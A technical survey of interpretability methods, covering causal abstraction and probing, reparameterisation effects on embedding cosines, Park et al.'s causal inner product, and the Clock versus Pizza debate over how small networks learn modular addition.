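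Causal abstraction tests whether a model follows a particular algorithm, which requires more than evidence that the model uses some information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the result somewhere and then adds z. To test this with an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the value from the place where the result is supposedly stored, which should be 9. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the value in the same place with the copy. If the hypothesis is correct, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

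The same paper describes a tiny network in which a probe would mislead a researcher. The network computes three intermediate values, x + y, x + y + z and z, and multiplies them by the output weights 0, 1 and 0. A probe can recover x + y perfectly from the first value. But when the inputs sum to 6, replacing that value with 9 leaves the output at 6, because its output weight is 0.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a version of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for places where it stored the logical relation between two matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences. They could detect this relation with probes almost everywhere they looked, but changing it through interchange interventions had the predicted effect in only a few places. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that many other ways of intervening on a model,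 including deleting concepts, fit the same mathematical framework.

Current papers apply the same standard. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) both cite amnesic probing as evidence that a model may not use information that can be read from it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does not count probing by itself as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. It warns that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting word frequency instead. This risk is especially serious for embedding matrices because frequency shapes much of their geometry.

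Joshi and colleagues compare the models to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. By this reasoning, if the models differ only in F, measuring E more carefully cannot replace an intervention.

### A theorem about brackets

The underdetermination argument concerns E, but a similar problem affects other parts of a model when researchers study them one at a time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved this for transformers that process brackets. The task is to continue a sequence such as "[(" so that every bracket closes in the right order, as in "[()]" but not "[(])". In the bounded version, brackets can nest only to a fixed depth.

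The textbook method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open, and always closes the most recent one. One might therefore expect a transformer to attend to the most recent open bracket. Wen and colleagues found that it need not. Their main theorem says that, to predict perfectly, a two-layer transformer must satisfy the condition

(a − b) W_Q W_Kᵀ (o − c)ᵀ = 0.

Here o and c are the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its partner, and a and b are its vectors for any two closing brackets that might be the current token. W_Q and W_K are the second layer's query and key matrices. The condition means that the difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket is the current token. The pair's contributions can then cancel, as they should, because a completed pair doesn't affect what comes next.

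Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every token equal weight and so reveals nothing about the task. With equal weights, the contributions of "(" and ")" in "[()" can cancel, leaving only "[". The feed-forward stage can then compute that the next closing bracket must be "]".

The theorem makes several assumptions. The first layer's output for a bracket must depend only on the bracket's type and depth. The model must minimise squared error on sequences of every length, whereas language models normally train with a different measure of error. The condition is necessary only if every bracket also contributes to the attention output after normalisation. It is sufficient only if the vectors for different brackets are linearly independent and the feed-forward stage is large enough.

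Wen and colleagues prove a separate theorem about single weight matrices. They start with a large transformer with random weights and pick any one of its matrices. They show that, with high probability, there are two ways to set some of the model's weights to zero so that the resulting models closely approximate two different smaller transformers but share the same chosen matrix. The large model needs wider layers than the smaller ones and four times as many of them, and the proof uses a modified form of normalisation. The extra layers make the result possible because the chosen matrix may belong to a layer that has almost no effect.

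These theorems show that misleading solutions exist, but not that training tends to find them, so Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer models on sequences with two types of bracket. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to brackets as a stack-based solution would. Across 40 models trained from different random starting values, attention patterns on one sequence differed by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output in a simple form. Training can thus leave a component almost arbitrary or determine it quite closely, depending on the architecture.

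The results do not apply to reading all the weights together, and Wen and colleagues say the results do not conflict with research that reconstructs whole circuits. The theorem about single matrices also assumes that the model takes vectors as input, not tokens, so it does not cover the embedding matrix E, for which the simpler argument with E⁻¹ is enough.

### What running a model can miss

Running a model provides evidence only about the inputs researchers try. Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentence pairs in their study of BERT, which already gave them a million ordered combinations for each intervention. The proposed algorithm matched BERT's behaviour on only some of the pairs, and they limit their conclusions to that subset. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which removing a group of components suppressed a behaviour on the test inputs, but the finding did not hold for other kinds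 of input.

Interventions can also give a false positive, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed with models from the Pythia family. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The researchers used interchange interventions to test whether the models followed a proposed algorithm for this task. Before each swap, a trained function called an alignment map converted the activations into new coordinates, and its inverse converted them back afterwards.

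With a flexible enough alignment map, the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. The map supplied the structure the researchers were looking for. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs produce different activations, much as the argument about E requires different tokens to have different rows. In both cases, a flexible enough function can map distinct vectors to any values the researcher chooses.

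Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that models do not always do so. Claims based on interventions therefore need linking assumptions too. Repeating the test on an untrained model is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so comparing how complex the map must be for the trained and untrained models is more informative than the match itself.

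## Whether angles and lengths in the matrix mean anything

Most claims about embedding matrices start from cosines, lengths and distances. These are calculated from the stored weights, but different weights can compute exactly the same function. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a test for whether a measured quantity is a property of the model or only of the weights as written. A quantity fails the test if rewriting the weights can change it without changing the model's function.

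### One function, many sets of angles

The simplest case is a model that looks up a token's row in E and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace E by EA and W by A⁻¹W. Since

(EA)(A⁻¹W) = EW,

every output stays the same, but the token vectors are different.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.60. If A triples the second channel, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0.6, 2.4), and the cosine falls to 0.6/2.47 = 0.24. If A divides the second channel by three instead, the cosine rises to 0.91. Other choices of A can give these two tokens any cosine between −1 and 1.

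Yao, Li and Liu sort common measures by the changes that they survive. The cases that matter most for an embedding matrix are these:

| Change made to every vector | What it preserves | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | lengths, distances, cosines | individual entries |
| Multiplication by one positive number | cosines, nearest neighbours | lengths, distances |
| Addition of one constant vector | distances, differences between tokens | lengths, cosines |
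| Multiplication by any invertible matrix | rank, parallel differences, what a linear probe can separate | lengths, cosines, nearest neighbours, principal components |

A linear probe can perform equally well after the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix, because its weights can change to compensate. This is not quite true if the researcher penalizes large weights when training the probe, as is common, because the penalty depends on the choice of coordinates.

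### What a transformer fixes

In a transformer, the token's vector starts a running sum, often called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. To keep the model's output the same after multiplying E by A, we have to multiply everything else that writes into the sum by A and everything that reads from it by A⁻¹. The output is then exactly the same, so the running sum does not by itself determine the angles between token vectors.

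Normalisation does. Before a layer reads a vector, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. Tripling one channel changes the sizes of different vectors by different factors, and no fixed matrix can undo this. Rotations and reflections preserve every length, and uniform scaling multiplies all lengths by the same factor, which the division cancels. No other matrices work for all possible vectors, and these leave the cosines in E unchanged. (Before rotating, one has to multiply the gains into the matrices that follow them, which is also exact.)

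Tying the input and output embeddings has a similar effect, even without normalisation. If E becomes EA, the output matrix U must become U(A⁻¹)ᵀ to keep the logits the same. In a tied model, E and U are the same matrix, so A must equal (A⁻¹)ᵀ, which is true only of rotations and reflections.

The simple argument against cosines therefore fails for the input matrix of a standard transformer. But some exact freedoms remain, depending on the design:

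- In GPT-2, one can add a constant vector to every token vector and subtract it from every position vector. The input to the first layer stays the same. Because the table is tied, every logit shifts by the same amount, which softmax ignores. Adding (10, 10) to the two vectors in the example would raise their cosine from 0.60 to 0.998.
- Pythia has separate tables, and its layers subtract the mean of a vector's entries before reading it. One can therefore add the same number to every entry of a token's row in E, and a different number for each token, without changing any prediction.
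- In an untied model, one can double a gain in the final normalisation and halve the corresponding channel throughout U. The logits stay the same, but the cosines between the rows of U change. Multiplying the gains into U before computing cosines removes this ambiguity.

Yao, Li and Liu accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles are real even if other weights would do the same job. They add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from these angles must first show that they recur across random seeds and training runs.

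### The angles inside a layer

Even when the angle between two embeddings is well defined, a layer's learned gains may change it before the vectors reach that layer's weight matrices. The example vectors have a cosine of 0.60 in E, but it becomes 0.24 in a layer with gains of 1 and 3, and 0.91 in a layer with gains of 3 and 1.

The cosine after the gains isn't uniquely correct either, because a gain of 3 is equivalent to a gain of 1 followed by a matrix whose weights for that channel are three times as large. In attention, the gains, the query matrix and the key matrix together determine the scores. Multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, and the factor can also differ between channels.

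Angles between keys therefore depend on how the weights are written. Yao, Li and Liu give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. In models that encode position by rotation, fewer changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, but each pair of channels that rotates together can still have its own scale.

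A vector's length matters even though each layer normalises its input, because the layer adds its output to the vector as it was before normalisation. Adding (0, 1) turns the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees, but turns (10, 0) by only about 6. The same output therefore changes the direction of a token's vector less if that vector is longer. Only the vector's length relative to the layers' outputs matters, since scaling them all by the same factor has no effect.

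### Cosine similarity in regularised models

The best-known warning about cosines comes from work on recommender systems. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear models that give each user and item a vector and predict the user's choices from dot products. They compared two kinds of regularisation, which penalises large values during training.

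One kind of penalty applies only to the product of the two tables. Multiplying a channel by some number in one table and dividing it by the same number in the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, but the cosines between items depend on these arbitrary numbers. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of numbers makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero without changing the recommendations.

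The other kind of penalty applies to each table separately, much as weight decay does. Rescaling the tables can then change the penalty even if their product stays the same. For example, 1 × 6 and 2 × 3 both equal 6, but the sum of squares is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second. This penalty makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the best measure of similarity in meaning.

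They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. With the penalty on the product, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

They prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems because layers may be regularised differently. This is partly right for transformers. The channels of an untied output matrix can be rescaled because the final gains can absorb the change, but normalisation and the shared sum prevent this in the input matrix. Regularisation can still influence which angles training produces in the input matrix, so a cosine there may partly reflect the training settings even though it is unique.

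Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is applying cosines to vectors trained for dot products. If training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling the channels would break that constraint. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. The proof does not account for some special cases, such as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which can both keep their length while one channel grows and the other shrinks. Such cases are unlikely in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. But the argument does not apply to GPT-2 or Llama, because their training does not fix the lengths of the embedding vectors.

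### The shared mean direction

If all token vectors lean in the same direction, even unrelated tokens have a positive cosine. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, give a formula for this in their work on text diffusion, which generates text by gradually removing noise. Suppose a shared direction accounts for a fraction ρ of each vector's squared length, and the rest is specific to the token. Then

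cosine = ρ + (1 − ρ) × (cosine between the token-specific parts).

If ρ is 0.5, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.5, and two tokens whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.2 reach 0.6. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the mean vector from every row before computing cosines. Some also remove the largest principal components.

When every token has the same ρ, the shared direction raises all cosines but does not change the order of a token's neighbours. When ρ varies, the order can change too, and subtracting one mean vector removes only part of the effect. This matters in GPT-2, where tokens with and without a leading space differ along the mean direction. Subtracting the mean may also discard information, since the mean direction in GPT-2 is related to token frequency.

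Whether subtracting the mean is justified depends on the matrix. Adding the same vector to every row of an output matrix doesn't change the predictions, so the mean is arbitrary and subtracting it removes nothing the model uses for scoring. The same is true of GPT-2's tied matrix, because the position vectors can absorb the change. In an untied model without position vectors, the mean of the input matrix affects the calculation because it changes the result of normalisation.

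In many recent models, token vectors have only a small component along a shared direction. Jia and colleagues sampled 4,096 tokens from the input matrix of each of eight models and compared them with the rest of the vocabulary, without subtracting the mean. The average cosine ranged from 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.030 in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and in each model between 94.8% and 99.9% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was much higher, at 0.23 to 0.49, so a shared direction cannot explain why those neighbours are close.

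However, the eight models are not independent. One is a DeepSeek model built on another, Qwen3-8B, and the two have almost the same figures. The results also do not carry over to GPT-2, which has a large mean vector.

### An inner product from the output matrix

Another response is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that does not depend on how the weights are written. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this for the output matrix. It starts from the observation that the predictions stay the same if every output vector γ becomes Aγ + β and every final vector λ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. A transformer's final gains can absorb only some of these changes, but the training objective depends only on the predictions, so it does not favor one version over another.

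Park and colleagues therefore add their own principle, that the directions of any two causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. They call an inner product causal if it meets this condition. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

To find one, they assume that knowing the value of one concept for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary says nothing about the value of a separable concept. If the word is French, for instance, that should not make it more likely to refer to a woman. (Their proof needs only a lack of correlation.) This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

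⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v.

Here u and v are differences between output vectors, and C is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors, with each token counted once. If each output vector γ becomes Aγ + β, then C becomes ACAᵀ and the extra matrices cancel, so the result is the same however the weights are written.

In effect, the formula divides by the variance in each principal direction, which is called whitening. This can change angles considerably, as it does in the toy table from the beginning, with "cat" at (3, 4), "dog" at (4, 3), "the" at (1, 0) and "of" at (0, 1). The difference between "cat" and "the" is (2, 4), and the difference between "dog" and "of" is (4, 2). Their ordinary cosine is 0.8. The product of their components is 18 along the diagonal, where the variance is 4.5, and −2 at right angles to it, where the variance is 0.5. The causal inner product is therefore 18/4.5 − 2/0.5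 = 0, which makes the two differences perpendicular after whitening.

Park and colleagues tested their theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including male–female, singular–plural and English–French. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words such as "king" and "queen".

- For 26 of the 27 concepts, a pair left out of the average lined up with the direction much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.
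- Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, were less so.
- The French–Spanish direction separated the model's final vectors for French and Spanish Wikipedia passages. The male–female direction did not.
- They multiplied the male–female direction by C⁻¹ and added the result to the final vector for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and with a larger addition "king" dropped out of the top five.

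In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the approach to over 900 concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. When they repeated the later study's analysis, words for joy were roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words and an output matrix of random numbers gave the same result. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have fewer, but with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

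The objection greatly weakens the evidence from perpendicular concepts, but it does not explain the other results for LLaMA-2. In a random matrix, the difference between "king" and "queen" would not line up with the difference between "man" and "woman", and we would have no particular reason to expect a direction computed from it to make "queen" more likely. These results support the concept directions, but they do not show that this inner product is the right one. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing it over the other inner products in the family.

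Gradient descent may explain why ordinary cosines often work reasonably well. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows, in a simplified model of language, that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular by the ordinary dot product, even though the objective does not require this.

### What equivalent models have in common

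*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) examines which properties two models must share if they give identical probabilities to every next token after every text. An earlier result by Roeder and colleagues covers pairs with the same number of dimensions. If one model's final vectors span all its dimensions, and the differences between its output vectors do too, then an invertible matrix turns its final vectors into those of the other model. The two models' output vectors are also related by an invertible matrix, apart from a constant shift.

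Marconato and colleagues extend this to models of different widths and to models that leave some dimensions unused. The correspondence then holds only within the subspace that affects the predictions. Outside it, the vectors can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

Cosines and lengths are therefore not among the properties that such models must share, but certain linear relations are. Suppose that, within the relevant subspace, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". This is true exactly when there is a number β such that, after every possible text,

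log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β · log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)].

If β is 1, any text that makes "easiest" ten times as likely as "easy" also makes "luckiest" ten times as likely as "lucky". Parallel differences in an output matrix therefore constrain the model's behaviour on all texts. In practice, the differences are only roughly parallel, and the theorem does not establish how well the equation holds then.

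A similar result applies to some linear probes. Suppose a linear function of a text's final vector predicts how the model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" if it came right after the text. Under suitable conditions, such a function then exists for every model that makes the same predictions.

These theorems require identical predictions and a shared vocabulary, and two separately trained models are very unlikely to make identical predictions. The theorems also cover only the final vectors and the output matrix. No similar guarantee exists for the input matrix, because two models can make the same predictions even if no linear map connects their input matrices, as the construction F = g ∘ E⁻¹ showed. So when the input matrices of separately trained models resemble each other, the resemblance must come from their training data, architecture or training process.

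## Whether one geometry can serve different algorithms

Small networks trained on modular addition are the best-studied case of separately trained embedding matrices that look alike. The answer to a modular sum is the remainder after dividing a + b by some number p, so 10 + 3 = 1 when p is 12, as on a clock face. The network receives a and b as two tokens and outputs the remainder. There are only p² possible inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them. After training, the embeddings of the numbers usually lie on circles, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about how the networks use these circles to compute the answer.

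### Two ways to add on a circle

On each circle, the embedding of the number a is approximately

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to p. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, as on a clock. With k = 5, they are 150 degrees apart. A trained matrix usually contains several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

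In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer and described a procedure that researchers now call the Clock. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then scores each candidate answer c by the dot product of this result with (cos wc, sin wc). The score is cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Attention can compute the products because it multiplies quantities derived from the tokens.

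Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a different procedure that starts from the same embeddings. The Pizza takes their average:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average points at half the required angle, or in exactly the opposite direction. The network therefore has to double the angle, and absolute values are enough for this because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They also remove the ambiguity between opposite directions. A feed-forward stage can easily compute an absolute value with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c is then approximately

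|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

For 10 + 3 with p = 12 and k = 1, the embeddings are (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1).

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the embeddings | multiply: (0.87, 0.50) | average: (0.25, 0.07) |
| Angle of the result | 30° | 15° |
| Double the angle with absolute values | not needed | (0.18, 0.09), at about 27° |
| Scores for the answers 0, 1 and 2 | 0.87, 1.00, 0.87 | 0.18, 0.21, 0.17 |

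Both procedures choose 1, but the Pizza's scores are low because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average lies near the centre. The sum 0 + 1 has the same answer, and the Pizza formula gives it a score of 0.97, compared with 0.26 for 10 + 3. The Clock formula gives both a score of 1. The Pizza fails if two numbers are exactly opposite, because the average of every such pair is the centre of the circle. It can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, for example, although the sums are different. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are often closer together on another.

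Both procedures use the same embedding matrix and differ only in what the layers do with it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which looks for modular addition in image generators, therefore requires terms that combine a factor from *a* with a factor from *b*, not just a periodic pattern somewhere in the network.

### Identical circles, different outputs

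Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums for p = 59. One model had ordinary attention. In the other, every attention weight had the same fixed value, so attention could add the two tokens' vectors but not multiply them. Both models learned to answer every question correctly.

The researchers also calculated circularity, which requires only the embedding matrix. Circularity measures how closely each of the first four principal components follows a single cosine wave across the 59 numbers. Both models scored about 99.8%, but two other measures distinguished them.

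| Measure | What it requires | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circularity | the embedding matrix | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | gradients of the logits | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | the correct answer's logit for every pair | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, E_a and E_b. Each gradient is the direction in which moving that embedding raises the logit fastest. In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum E_a + E_b, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In the Clock, the gradient for E_a has the angle w(c − b) and the gradient for E_b has the angle w(c − a), so their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b). For 10 + 3 on the clock face, it is −0.87. Zhong and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over 100 random combinations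 of a, b and c. A pure Clock would average about 0, so the ordinary model's 33% does not exactly match either procedure.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. The researchers group all pairs by this difference, calculate the standard deviation of the logit within each group, and divide the average by the standard deviation across all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, and close to 1 if it has no effect.

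Neither measure can be computed from the embedding matrix alone, because both depend on what the layers do with the embeddings. A third test also depends on the layers. The researchers removed all but one circle from the matrix and ran the altered model. With constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The Clock's 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor has an average of about 0.64 and a mean square of 0.5, so each formula should explain about 0.64²/0.5 = 81% of the variation produced by the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same figure in artificial logits made with each formula, and warns that explained variance alone cannot tell the procedures apart.

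Knowing the architecture would not be enough to identify the algorithm either. When Zhong and colleagues increased the share of ordinary attention relative to constant attention, the trained models switched from Pizza to Clock at a certain proportion, and wider models switched at a higher one. After several attempts, they also trained a model that used Pizza with fully ordinary attention and vectors of 1,024 entries. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 0.995.

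### Circles that contribute little

The embedding matrix of the constant-attention model contained six circles. The model answered 99.7% of questions correctly with only three of them, and 16.7% with only the other three. Because all six are visible in the matrix, someone looking at it might reasonably assume that the model depends on all of them.

The less important circles are companions of the main ones. On a companion circle, numbers are spaced at twice the angle, so two numbers opposite each other on the main circle coincide on the companion. The companion can therefore help with the pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles worst. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions form early in training for this reason and that weight decay later reduces their role. In one model they examined after 600 rounds of training, removing a companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

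Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that companion frequencies matter more than accuracy suggests. In their main constant-attention model, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86). They traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave raises the correct answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weak, so the outputs look like a Clock's. When they isolated the part of the neurons' output that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 compared with 0.85). This fits the earlier results, since Zhong and colleagues had tested the formulas after removing all but one circle.

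Yip and colleagues also worked out how the feed-forward stage doubles the angle. Let t be half the required angle. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(t + φ)), and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

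They used the weights alone to prove an upper bound of 48 to 70% on the relative error of this approximation, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3 to 5%. Reading weights can thus reveal how a Pizza works, but the evidence comes from the feed-forward weights as well as the embeddings.

A circle can also be present without being visible in a plot. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their threshold for circularity, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones did. Some plots showed lines or looping curves instead. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reproduced such plots and found that the two plotted components belonged to different circles. Plotting one circle's horizontal coordinate against another's vertical coordinate gives a looping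 curve. The embedding matrix is enough to reveal the circles here, because a Fourier transform of each component shows its frequency.

### Circles in front of untrained layers

Zhong and Andreas trained transformers with frozen random layers on four tasks. In one of them, addition modulo 199, the number embeddings again formed circles. With vectors of 16 entries instead of 1,024, accuracy on this task fell from 100% to 1.3%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing.

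The success required training at both ends of the model:

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy on training sums | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Token and position embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Token embeddings and output matrix | 100% | 100% |

Everything such a model learns is in its tables, which is encouraging for someone who wants to study embeddings on their own, but the model still needs its layers to add. Each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one number, and the two numbers in a question are first combined in the layers. The random layers must therefore already turn certain pairs of vectors into something from which the output matrix can produce the sum, and training found such vectors. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 73% of the total variation in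 the embeddings, compared with 42% in fully trained models, so training had concentrated the inputs in fewer dimensions. In another experiment, random transformers learned to imitate small target networks, but their error rose sharply when the target had more than 12 dimensions.

Both readings are correct, because one is about where the model stores what it has learned and the other is about where it computes. Frozen-layer models memorise random associations poorly, which shows how much the embeddings depend on the layers, since random layers are very unlikely to contain a useful calculation for arbitrary answers. Even per trainable parameter, the frozen-layer model stored only 0.41 bits, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one.

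Zhong and Andreas had to run the model to identify its algorithm. They measured a distance irrelevance of 0.88 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.88, and described the solution as Clock-like. The distance irrelevance supports that description, but the gradient symmetricity is closer to the Pizza's value of 1 than to the Clock's average of 0. Their warning about inspecting parameter matrices without studying behaviour applies here, since the layers that do the adding contain only random numbers.

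If circles form in front of random layers too, they probably depend more on the task and the training method than on a particular algorithm. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why. Spreading the p output vectors as far apart as possible takes p − 1 dimensions. Compared with a flat circle, this reduces the prediction error by no more than a fixed amount, while the extra weight decay penalty grows in proportion to p. With enough weight decay, the circle is therefore the better solution. The embeddings then settle into the same plane as the output vectors, because the training signal that reaches them lies in that plane and weight decay shrinks everything outside it. The theory starts from an output matrix that already lies in a plane, whereas most trained networks use several circles.

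According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting values determine which frequencies it ends up with. Two matrices with different circles may therefore belong to networks that compute sums in the same way.

### A disc in both models

In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the Clock and Pizza models use the same algorithm after all. They compared the two models that Zhong and colleagues had released with two networks that have no attention. One adds the two embeddings before its feed-forward stage, and the other concatenates them.

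They recorded the input to every neuron, before ReLU, for all 3,481 pairs and grouped the neurons by frequency. McCracken and colleagues had already found that most neurons in the first feed-forward layer receive a sum of two waves, one for each number:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

Each neuron has its own phases φ and ψ, and the shape of the group's activity depends on how they are related. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the sum can be rewritten as

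(cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ.

All neurons in the group then depend on the same two quantities, the coordinates of E_a + E_b. Sums of two points on a circle fill a disc, so the group's activity forms a disc, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the group depends on four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Its activity then forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and one for b.

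A Clock's attention layer has already added the angles, so the inputs to the neurons should form a single circle instead of either shape. All pairs with the same sum should share a point on that circle.

The researchers found a disc in the Pizza model, the network that adds its embeddings, and the Clock model. Two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in each. The concatenating network had a torus, and each of four components explained about 25% of the variation. The Clock model's neurons were also most active when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on the difference between a and b as the mark of a Pizza model.

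To see whether this was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks of each of the four types and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. When φ = ψ, the strongest response comes when a = b. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was 0.03 between ordinary and constant attention, and 0.17 and 0.20 between these two and the concatenating network. They also trained networks with up to three layers and counted the holes in the shapes that each layer's activity formed. With either kind of attention, the first layer's activity mostly formed a disc, and activity in later layers formed a disc or a circle.

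They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. In their view, all four types of network compute the same map from a torus to a circle, and some map the torus to a disc first. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b projects the torus linearly onto the disc.

Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. When they calculated gradient symmetricity for every combination of a, b and c, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.78, and the groups were clearly different even though individual networks overlapped. In the same appendix, they describe both kinds as far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with a disc made by adding vectors. In networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also received a term that depends on the sum a + b, as in a Clock. The researchers attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer.

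The released Clock model may therefore be mostly a Pizza with some Clock-like multiplication. Its distance irrelevance of 0.85 does not rule this out, because Yip and colleagues show that a network can use the Pizza algorithm internally and still produce logits that resemble a Clock's. The disc describes nearly all the variation in the neurons' inputs, but the small remainder can still affect the outputs.

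### What remains of the counterexample

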